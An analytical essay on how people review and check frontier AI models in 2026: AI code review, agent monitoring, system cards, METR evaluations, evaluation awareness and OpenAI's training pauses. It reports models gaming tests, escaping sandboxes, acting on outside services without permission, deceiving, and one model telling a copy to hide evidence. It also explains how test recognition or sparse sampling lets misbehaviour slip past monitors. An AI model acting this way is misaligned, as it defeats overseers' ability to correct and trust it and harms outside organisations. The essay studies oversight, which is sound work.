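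Suppose reviewing is a fifth of the work of building a model, so r is 0.2. If AI did the rest instantly, reviewing would still take as long as before, so the whole job would go at most five times faster. The table shows the smaller speedups before that limit, and what would happen if people also learned to review in half the time.

| How much faster the other work becomes | Overall speed-up | Share of the remaining time that goes on review | Overall speed-up if review takes half as long |
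|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 times | 33% | 2 times |
| 4 times | 2.5 times | 50% | 3.3 times |
| 10 times | 3.6 times | 71% | 5.6 times |
| 50 times | 4.6 times | 93% | 8.6 times |
| Free | 5 times | 100% | 10 times |

Halving review time adds more to overall speed than raising the other work from 10 to 50 times its old speed. The table also shows why reviewers feel the pressure early. Once the other work goes four times faster, people spend half their time reviewing, even though each change takes no longer to review than before.

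Anthropic's staff seem to have reached about this point. In October 2026 the company published a study of how AI had changed its workforce, based on staffing and usage data, surveys and 17 interviews. It estimated that in some teams, reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions could take more than half the working week, according to iXBT's *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026). Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* adds that agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, the share of interactive sessions spent setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% to 22%.

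Review alone can't explain why research went less than twice as fast in August. If review takes a fifth of the work and everything else goes ten times faster, research could go more than three times as fast, according to the table. Either the other work has sped up much less than the amount of code suggests, or other things are also slowing research. People still have to choose goals, and experiments have to wait for computing power, which OpenAI expects to become a more important limit as other limits disappear.

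There is now too much code for engineers to review it as they used to. An engineer who spent eight hours a week reviewing code in 2024 would need 360 hours a week to review 45 times as much at the same speed. Even an engineer who spent an entire 40-hour week on review could keep up only if it had taken less than an hour a week in 2024. Much of the new code may be routine and quick to read, but engineers must also be reading faster, skipping some of it or leaving some to AI.

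Review delays a company in a hurry, but the case for relying on human checks depends on that delay. As long as nothing goes into the codebase until a person has understood it, research can't run ahead of human understanding. A tool that helps people understand changes sooner shortens the delay and keeps the check. If people approve changes they haven't understood, the company gains just as much speed, and its records still show that a human approved every change.

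### What an automated reviewer catches

Anthropic has given part of its code review to Claude, which automatically checks proposed changes for bugs, security flaws and other defects before anyone can merge them. In a test on old changes, the company found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot website.

These bugs had got past every check that existed at the time, so catching a third of them is a real improvement. But Anthropic ran the test on past mistakes, which it attributes to engineers among the best in the world at this work. Claude now writes most of the new code, and a Claude reviewer may be worse at spotting the mistakes a Claude author tends to make. The author and the reviewer may even be the same version, prone to missing the same mistakes.

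The reviewer also has far more code to read. If the number of serious bugs per line stayed the same and the reviewer caught a third of them, then with eight times as much code, more than five times as many bugs would still get through. The real result may be better. Anthropic believes Claude's code was worse than its engineers' in late 2025 but about as good by mid-2026, though not all of its staff agree. The October study found no sign that code quality was falling, according to *Anthropic 报告*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

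Website incidents are also a favourable test for the reviewer, because somebody notices when a website breaks. A subtle flaw in the data or rewards that shape the next model might never cause an incident, and nobody could then work out what share of such flaws the reviewer had missed. These flaws matter most for trusting a successor.

Anthropic checks the behaviour of its agents in a similar way. In August 2026 about 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering at any one time on its main internal platform. An automated monitor screened every action before the agent carried it out. It analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked more than 20,000, or about one in 47,000. A separate system read records of what agents had already done and flagged about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reached a human each week.

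People therefore looked at about one in 2,000 of the flagged records. This may be a sensible use of limited attention if the automated systems rank the cases well. But to find out whether they do, people would also have to read some records the systems had not flagged.

### Checking work that nobody on the staff built

Deep Blue's programmers knew how it searched because they had written the search. Someone who approves a model whose training code Claude wrote has to get that knowledge another way. Auditors and building inspectors also check work they didn't do, but an inspector knows how people build houses and can ask the builder why a wall is where it is.

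That kind of knowledge may be getting scarcer inside AI companies. One Anthropic employee said in mid-2026 that they hadn't written any code for about five months. Beginners fell from 27% of the company's new technical hires in January 2025 to 9% in June 2026. As iXBT points out, the study can't show that AI caused this. But a company that trains few beginners will later have fewer people who learned to review by first doing the work.

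Colleagues also used to learn about each other's problems by being asked for help. At OpenAI, researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main technical support channels, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions. Agents are solving the problems instead, which is a good sign for productivity, but fewer people hear about what went wrong. Another Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks for no apparent reason and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

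A reviewer can ask Claude to explain its code, and the explanation will often be right. But Claude is explaining its own work, and Recchia and colleagues found that people who checked an AI's answers became more confident even in the wrong ones. Many of the reviewer's other sources, such as test results, automated reviews and monitoring reports, also come from AI systems. People can still refuse to merge a change or train a model, but they increasingly depend on tools from the previous generation to tell when they should.

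Companies could preserve some independent knowledge by having engineers trace a random sample of changes as thoroughly as they would have in 2024. With 45 times as much code, an engineer who used to spend eight hours a week on review would need 18 hours a week for a 5% sample and less than four for a 1% sample. The smaller sample would probably reveal a mistake that Claude makes often, but if a single change contained a deliberate flaw, there would be a 99% chance that the sample left it out.

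## How the models of 2026 were judged before release

An engineer who traces a sample of code learns how people and agents built a model. Before release, a company also examines the finished model, and this check is the closest to the one in the reply. Anthropic describes each examination in a system card, a report on the model's abilities, its risks and the tests of both. It published cards for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The gaps were 39, 21 and 48 days, all shorter than the two months assumed for a check in the earlier counts. But the checks overlap, because Anthropic also tests versions of a model saved at several points during training.

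Fable and Mythos are two names for the same model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that general users get Fable, which has strict safeguards on hacking and biology, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos.

### What Anthropic examined in Claude Opus 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is more than 190 pages long. The company ran most of the tests itself and credits outside organisations with the rest. It compared the results with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules it wrote for itself that describes levels of ability at which a model could contribute to a catastrophe.

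| Part of the check | Evidence | Who or what judges |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | Tests of coding, mathematics, biology and hacking | Mostly fixed tests with known answers |
| Behaviour | Simulated situations, and records of the model at work inside the company | Mostly other AI models, plus staff who report what they notice |
| Internal workings | Signals inside the neural network that indicate what it is representing | A judge model that scores the readings |
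| Effect on AI research | The trend in test scores, research tasks, internal measures of speed | Anthropic's staff, who interpret the numbers |
| Risk verdict | All of this, compared with the company's last overall risk report | Anthropic |

The ability tests depend least on opinion. Anthropic reported five tests of hacking skill, and the UK's AI Security Institute ran others on simulated networks. Opus 5 was better than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, at finding flaws in software, but far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. In biology, Anthropic sometimes uses human judges. It can ask experts to probe a model, or it can run trials that compare people working with and without the model's help. It may skip these trials, which are slow, for a model that doesn't advance the frontier.

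Some thresholds are too vague for any test to show whether a model has passed them. One concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic writes that "it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold", so it treats Opus 5 as if it had passed it and applies the matching protections. This is sensible, and it works because the company already has protections against that kind of misuse. Treating every new model as a possible deceiver would be much more burdensome, since the company wants to use new models on its own systems.

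Anthropic judged behaviour mainly with an automated audit, in which AI models play out situations with the new model and score what it does. Opus 5 got the best overall result of any Claude model so far. Anthropic also monitored the model while staff used it. In fewer than 0.01% of cases, Opus 5 tried to get round a safety filter or a network restriction or, more rarely, to use a service without permission. Each time it was trying to finish the user's task. The monitoring found no case of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) or of evading oversight.

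Records of real work are better evidence than staged tests because the model has less reason to think it is being tested. But Anthropic could collect them only by using the model before the check was finished. The low rate also counts only what the monitor could recognise, so it would not include successful evasion of oversight.

Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 posed very low alignment risk because it had already judged Fable 5 to be very low risk, Opus 5 was no more capable overall, and the tests had found nothing new to worry about. It had argued similarly in May, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 found that the model did not advance the frontier. This reasoning applies the small-steps condition. It saves a great deal of effort, but any mistake in the verdict on the older model carries over to the verdict on the newer one.

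By September Anthropic had moved its verdict from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after it disclosed incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations that had gone wrong. The change did not result from a later model failing an ordinary test.

### METR's instrument runs out of long tasks

METR's time horizon is the best-known outside measurement of AI ability. METR usually reports the length of software task that a model completes half the time. In May 2026 it could only say that the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", because just 5 of its 228 tasks were that long. If a model solved three of those five, its true success rate on such tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%.

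METR (2026) had a different problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that stated the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon at 50% success | 95% confidence interval |
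|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, which is a year and a half of progress if the time horizon doubles every four months. The interval in the middle row runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as failure probably understates what the model could do honestly if it had to, and counting it as success credits the model with work it never did. METR considers none of the figures robust.

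METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend, which made a large jump unlikely. That inference was reasonable, but it weakens the measurement as a check. To replace a theory of trusting successors, human checks must confirm that each generation is only a little more capable than the last. METR's test could not confirm this, so METR used the expectation of a small step to interpret the result.

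In November METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR found it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results people can verify. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research at Anthropic, but was uncertain. Some of the evidence came from Anthropic, including a report that the model solved a clear majority of research tasks, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work. Mowshowitz suspects that METR doesn't get to run many tests of its own. When the tasks an outside tester can set are too short, the tester has to rely more on the developer's tasks.

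### Whether a model has doubled the pace of research

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace the company's researchers, or if AI has doubled the pace of progress. No test measures whether a model could replace a researcher. In July Anthropic wrote that Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its scientists and engineers, and in September its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 described that model as "far from substituting" for them. These judgements are useful because they come from people who work with the models every day, but nobody outside the company can check them.

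The company has also surveyed its staff on how they used the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February 2026 risk report relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see, including this survey. METR distrusted the survey partly because its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Surveys matter more as tests become less informative. The LessWrong user wunan quotes a commentator's summary of one Anthropic card, in which all the company's tests of AI research ability were close to saturation, meaning that models scored too near the maximum for the tests to tell them apart. Heavy users reported a median speed-up of two times and a mean of more than three, but wunan didn't believe the figures.

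The pace of progress is easier to measure, and the estimates rose quickly. Anthropic tracks it with its own version of the Epoch index of benchmark scores. According to Mowshowitz, the estimate was at least 1.5 times the earlier rate in the Opus 5.5 card and about 1.7 times in a later card for Haiku, a smaller model. For Mythos 5.2 it was 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When Anthropic refitted its estimate 100 times, 32 results were 2 or higher. Anthropic nevertheless judged that the model had not doubled the pace of its research.

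Mowshowitz thinks nobody could say that with confidence. Anthropic has a partial defence, because the policy counts only acceleration that AI causes. If AI accounted for 80% of the increase, as METR guessed, the 1.88 figure would fall to about 1.7. But the defence depends on that guess, and METR had already raised doubts about earlier models. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

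The day after it released Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it had met the threshold after all. The policy applies when the company observes or expects a certain acceleration, and Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models. It also warned in the filing that it had sometimes noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened, and might do so again.

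When Anthropic couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a biology threshold, it assumed that it had. For research speed, it assumed until the filing that the model had not crossed the threshold, although a third of its own refits were over the line. Both choices may be defensible, since the research-speed threshold is meant to give early warning and crossing it doesn't mean that a disaster is near. But choosing how to resolve each doubt gives Anthropic a lot of influence over the result. Mowshowitz, who agrees with most of the verdicts, complains that Anthropic doesn't say beforehand what score would change its mind.

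In his review of the *Claude Opus 4.6* system card, Mowshowitz agreed with the February release but wrote that Anthropic's process was breaking down and was not on track to get the right answer reliably by Opus 5.

### AI models as graders of AI models

An automated audit produces more transcripts than Anthropic's staff could read, so models do most of the reading. A judge model applies the same instructions to thousands of transcripts, and it can also judge an older model's transcripts for comparison. The company's researchers set the questions and review what the judge flags.

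This saves the human judges' time, but the grader may share the new model's blind spots, just as an AI code reviewer might. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. The Opus 5 card also includes a section called "Claude's review of this assessment". Such a review could be useful if it finds an error or omission, but finding none is weak evidence that the assessment is sound, because a model that wanted a favourable verdict would have no reason to object to one.

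Mistakes in tests can also change the systems that developers build next. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a program in which one AI agent rewrites both another agent and its own method of rewriting. Some test tasks used home-made security certificates, which software normally rejects, so the rewriting agent added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement with clean tests.

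No language model at an AI company improves itself in quite this way, but companies do train models using what they learn from tests. The researchers in this experiment also knew what they had planted. If a new model learned a habit from a bad test and its graders considered the habit normal, they would pass the model.

### Models that recognise a test

All of these tests assume that a model behaves much the same when nobody is testing it. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make that assumption false. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a simple case. BrowseComp asks a model to find obscure information on the web, and in some runs Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

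A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic looks for signs of this inside the network. An investigator with tools for reading the network's internal signals examines each audit transcript, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the signals connect the model's recognition of a test to something it chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares the share of transcripts that scored this high.

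| Model | Audit transcripts in which awareness of a test appeared to shape a choice |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

If the judge is right, Mythos 5.2's belief that it was in a test influenced what it did in more than two-fifths of the audit. cheema complains that the wording leaves even this unclear, and that Anthropic says little about how the belief changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The company tells its models that they may point out a suspected test but should behave as if the consequences could be real. If a model always did this, its awareness of being tested would be harmless, and cheema wants Anthropic to measure whether its models do.

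The effect of test awareness depends on which tests the model recognises. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it believes are real and never in one it recognises as a test. If it recognises a random 43% of all tests, auditors will find misbehaviour in 0.57% of them, an underestimate that judges could tolerate. But if it recognises 95% of the tests that offer it a chance to escape or seize control, because those look the most contrived, auditors will find misbehaviour in only 0.05% of those tests and miss most of what judges need to know.

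A model might also behave worse in a test than in reality because it thinks nothing is at stake. This makes one of Anthropic's most encouraging results hard to interpret. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a program away from everything outside it. The models could solve most of the tasks only by breaking out. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

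A fall this large probably means something, and Opus 5.5, which shows less awareness of being tested, had a similar rate of 3.3%. But Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic concedes makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. The models may have learned to respect the boundary or to recognise this kind of scenario, and the rate alone doesn't show which.

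### Reading a model's reasoning

Another way to tell the difference is to read the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought, and METR saw the model reasoning about its test environment. METR also found or learned of cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour, including incidents inside OpenAI in which the model tried to tell another copy of itself to hide evidence.

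METR took some comfort from this, because if OpenAI could catch a model doing these fairly obvious things, it could probably also catch a systematic attempt to gain power. METR credited OpenAI's monitoring and its decision not to train the model on its chain of thought, since such training would reward the model for hiding its intentions. METR said it might worry more if future models showed much less of this behaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. It thought an ordinary test before release could never rule this out, because that would take deep access to the company's internal systems.

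By METR's reasoning, no one can count the drop in sandbox escapes at Anthropic as good news until another source explains it. The chain of thought is the obvious source, but it may become less useful. OpenAI has acknowledged that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model since September 2026, is harder to monitor than that of earlier models. *AI 2027* imagined a complete break at Agent-3, which reasoned in numbers instead of English. A gradual decline would be harder to respond to, because no single release would force a company to conclude that it could no longer read its model's reasoning well enough.

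### The case for several kinds of evidence

Anthropic's reply is that it doesn't depend on any one of these tests. To judge how Mythos 5.2 would behave, it combined monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside tests and research on the model's internal workings. A model that recognized the staged tests might still give itself away in ordinary work or in signals it doesn't control. Mowshowitz describes the company's alignment case for Mythos 5.2 as a set of eight claims. The model's greater abilities weakened two of them, and it was better at acting covertly, which bears on a third. Anthropic argued that its conclusion had more support than it needed and still held.

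This is a strong reply to the complaint that one bad measurement could pass a dangerous model. It is weaker if several of the measurements share a flaw. AI models, often Claude models, do much of the work of monitoring, reviewing transcripts and scoring internal signals, so they could miss the same problems. Majority votes among copies of a model were disappointing for the same reason. Mowshowitz raises a related worry about arguing from changes. A company that explains away a small weakening at each release could keep using an argument long after it has stopped being convincing.

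Outside testers provide the most independent evidence. The AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design all tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release. Testers have also reached uncomfortable conclusions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a study described in its *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing.

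The companies still control what the testers see and publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. OpenAI changed none of the conclusions, but METR says the company could have blocked any that depended on private information. METR also warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. At Anthropic, according to a statement from McCandlish published by ETV Bharat, METR had complete independence to form its own conclusions, though the company redacted much of the evidence. In both cases the developer made the final decision about its own model.

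### Questions that people still answer well

Human judges do best when they know the subject and can examine a finished piece of work. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave teams of people 16 hours to complete demanding scientific projects with the model's help, and experts graded the results. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have done the work in that time without the model. But no report has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The experts found that the model cited research only superficially related to the problem and mistook minor variations on existing work for new ideas. They noticed these faults without a test designed in advance, and the faults supported Anthropic's judgement that the model could not substitute for a leading specialist.

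People can also judge whether an argument follows from its evidence, if they can see the evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, and found that the company had generally represented its evidence clearly. When METR later reviewed the February risk report, it found a gap in the argument, which Anthropic addressed in August. An AI grader could also look for such gaps, but METR's staff had the advantage of having no product to release.

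Their answers are much less reliable when they have to estimate how much AI has sped up their work, or what a model would do if it were sure nobody was watching. Even the expert grading is getting harder to do thoroughly. The graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days (three weeks), up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 were also released three weeks apart.

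## OpenAI's pauses of 2026 and proposals to slow the succession of models

A check protects people only if a bad result can stop the model, however good the judges are. The reply's third condition had a practical test in 2026, when OpenAI twice halted training of its most capable models and cancelled a planned release.

### Two halts and a cancelled release

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test acted without permission on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and of four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped any research in which a frontier model could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success,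 on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold longer.

OpenAI announced these steps on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It cited the July incident and early evidence that Astra, which it had not yet released, might reach the highest level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August under new security requirements, according to *Path to Astra* (2026).

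The second halt began on 20 September, when an agent in training gained internet access it was not supposed to have. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitor alerted staff after 15 minutes and that they stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then suspended training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* adds that frontier models no longer have internet access during training.

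During this second halt, on 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had not quite met the standard for staying within its authority and for telling users what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. The model had improved at persisting with hard tasks, but a model that keeps trying is also more likely to go beyond what the user allowed, and Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits.

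This is the clearest case so far of a developer's check working as the reply requires. Internal tests found the faults before any customer had the model, and OpenAI gave up a launch only weeks away. The decision became public the day Anthropic released a new model, so it can't have been easy commercially.

The case is less informative about models whose misbehaviour is harder to detect. GPT-6.1 Astra misbehaved openly enough for the tests to catch it, but a model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test would have passed. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI plans to keep the underlying model and give it more reinforcement learning for later versions of GPT-6. That is a reasonable way to repair a faulty product, but unless OpenAI keeps some tests out of the retraining, a later pass would be little evidence that the model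 was safe.

### Harm before the release review

In its simplest form, the reply is that people build a generation, check it and then use it. Reinforcement learning doesn't follow that order. A model in training already runs code and uses tools, sometimes for hours, so it can affect the outside world before there is a finished system to review. OpenAI was still training or testing the models that caused the July and September incidents, so even a perfect release review would not have prevented them.

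OpenAI believes, from tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards already on its released products would have prevented the July incident, but it hadn't applied them to the environment where the agents were working. Its monitoring had concentrated on staff use of frontier models and on the largest training runs, and didn't cover every run in which models had tools.

OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and all tool-using tests of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors examine a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing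 power as the work it covers.

This monitoring runs all the time, whereas the earlier counts assumed a single examination of each generation. Its value depends on how quickly somebody acts on an alert. The September alert arrived well within the 30-minute target, but if the alert was of the most serious kind, stopping the run took about five times as long as the August rule allowed. The delay did little damage because the agent had only reached a public chatbot. For the released version of Astra, OpenAI uses a monitor that stops suspicious activity automatically, which is much faster but also interrupts some legitimate work.

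Monitoring also has to find incidents that nobody has noticed. By late October, OpenAI's review of its models' past activity had led it to warn more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents.

### What obliges a company to stop

Nobody outside OpenAI forced it to halt training or cancel the release. Companies have written their own rules for such decisions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three leading companies' early policies and found that all three set conditions for halting development and deployment when safeguards were inadequate, and that all three allowed the company to change the policy later.

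In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and rolled back its commitment to pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The policy had committed the company to pausing the training of powerful models if their abilities outgrew its capacity to control them. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) explains that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In 2025 the policy had also called for an "affirmative case", in which Anthropic would have to identify the most pressing risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025).

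Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while the others carried on, the world might become less safe, because the least careful companies would set the pace. This argument has some merit, since a company that drops out also loses its influence over how others behave and its access to the most capable models for safety research. But the new rule depends on a significant lead, so it is weakest when companies are close together, which is when it matters most. The AI Futures Project found that the leading American companies were within about two months of one another, and with gaps that small the rule may never require anyone to stop.

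Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The new version may well be stricter, since OpenAI says it will cover training as well as deployment, but the company will still be able to rewrite it again.

The law adds only limited checks. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's and the European Union's requirements for frontier models. The framework covers models that OpenAI has released and, only in some cases, those it uses internally, so much of it applies at a later stage than the one where the incidents of July and September occurred. The federal government has so far relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and external auditors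 (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development*, 2026).

Other officials want stronger measures. Some members of Congress have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act. In *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, Rep. Lieu's office describes the bill as a response to the recent incidents. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from releasing new models without outside verification of their safety. Such an order would strengthen the release check but would not restrict training.

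### Making the case before training continues

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, and safety-critical industries have long used them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases in terms of deploying a system in a particular context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies them to the decision to develop a system, which includes training it. OpenAI moved in this direction after July. It now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and it held back its largest run while it gathered some of that evidence from smaller ones.

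Requiring a safety case for training would move the check to before harm can occur. It would also give the judges more to go on than an absence of findings. Anthropic considered Opus 5 low-risk partly because its tests had found nothing new to worry about. Under a safety case, the developer would also have to show that the tests would have found a problem if there had been one.

A safety case for training the next generation concerns a model that doesn't exist yet. Its evidence has to come from earlier or smaller models, so the case is only as good as the assumption that the next step is small. A developer can avoid some of this problem by arguing that the training environment would keep even a bad model from doing much harm. OpenAI's experience shows how fragile this argument can be. It strengthened its research environments in August, but when it set teams of its own agents to attack them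 in late September, the agents found previously unknown weaknesses and reached the internet. OpenAI repaired those weaknesses, and says it found no easy route that would also have hidden the agents from its monitors. This gives it a much better basis for a safety case than it had in August, though it did the work only after a second incident.

If the company that wants to train the model both writes the safety case and decides whether to accept it, the case could become a longer version of the existing internal review.

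### Evaluators inside the company

In September, Amodei (2026) suggested a partial answer in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has since begun working with such evaluators.

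This would strengthen the judge by giving outsiders the deep access that METR says ordinary pre-release tests lack. METR and Redwood Research, which already had some access, said on 22 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. The next day, OpenAI announced that it had resumed training, which by then had been running again for three weeks.

The evaluators in Amodei's September proposal can inspect and report, but they have no authority to stop anything. The comparison with banking somewhat overstates their power, since a bank supervisor has a regulator's legal powers, whereas METR depends on the company's permission. Amodei's November essay goes further by proposing federal legislation. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), companies would have to assess the risks before each new training run,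 before using a model internally, and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test the models, and a regulator could ban the release of one that was too dangerous. If Congress passed such a law, the power to stop would no longer rest only with the company, which loses money by stopping. However, the ban would apply only to release, and the July incident happened well before release.

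### Longer intervals between generations

Amodei also wants the generations to arrive more slowly. He thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because that year's models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very skilfully, so studying them would have taught researchers little about controlling dangerous ones. He considers current models an excellent source of evidence, and thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. In terms of the earlier dispute with Yudkowsky and Soares, he is betting that lessons from today's models will carry over to the first one that could overpower humans.

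On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns general abilities from data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving models' abilities to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Smaller-scale research continued, and the company said it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

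Anthropic will also try out a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research that makes future models more capable, though it may still use it for alignment and security work. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes this as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The rule applies at the right point, before a new model starts to speed up the company's research. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wants Congress to impose a 60 to 90 day wait on every frontier company.

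The difference between a 14-day wait and a 90-day wait is large. METR found that Anthropic was finishing a new internal model every five or six weeks. The table assumes a normal interval of five and a half weeks and assumes that the whole wait is added to it.

| Wait before a model may help to build the next | Time from one generation to the next | Generations per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 weeks | 9 |
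| 14 days | 7.5 weeks | 7 |
| 60 days | 14 weeks | 4 |
| 90 days | 18 weeks | 3 |

A 60-day wait would be long enough for the two-month check assumed in the earlier counts. A 14-day wait would be too short for the safety team's three-week test of Agent-2 in *AI 2027*. The table probably exaggerates the slowdown, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait. The improvements they saved up would also make the next step larger. A speed limit therefore helps the judges most when combined with a limit on how much a company may change at once.

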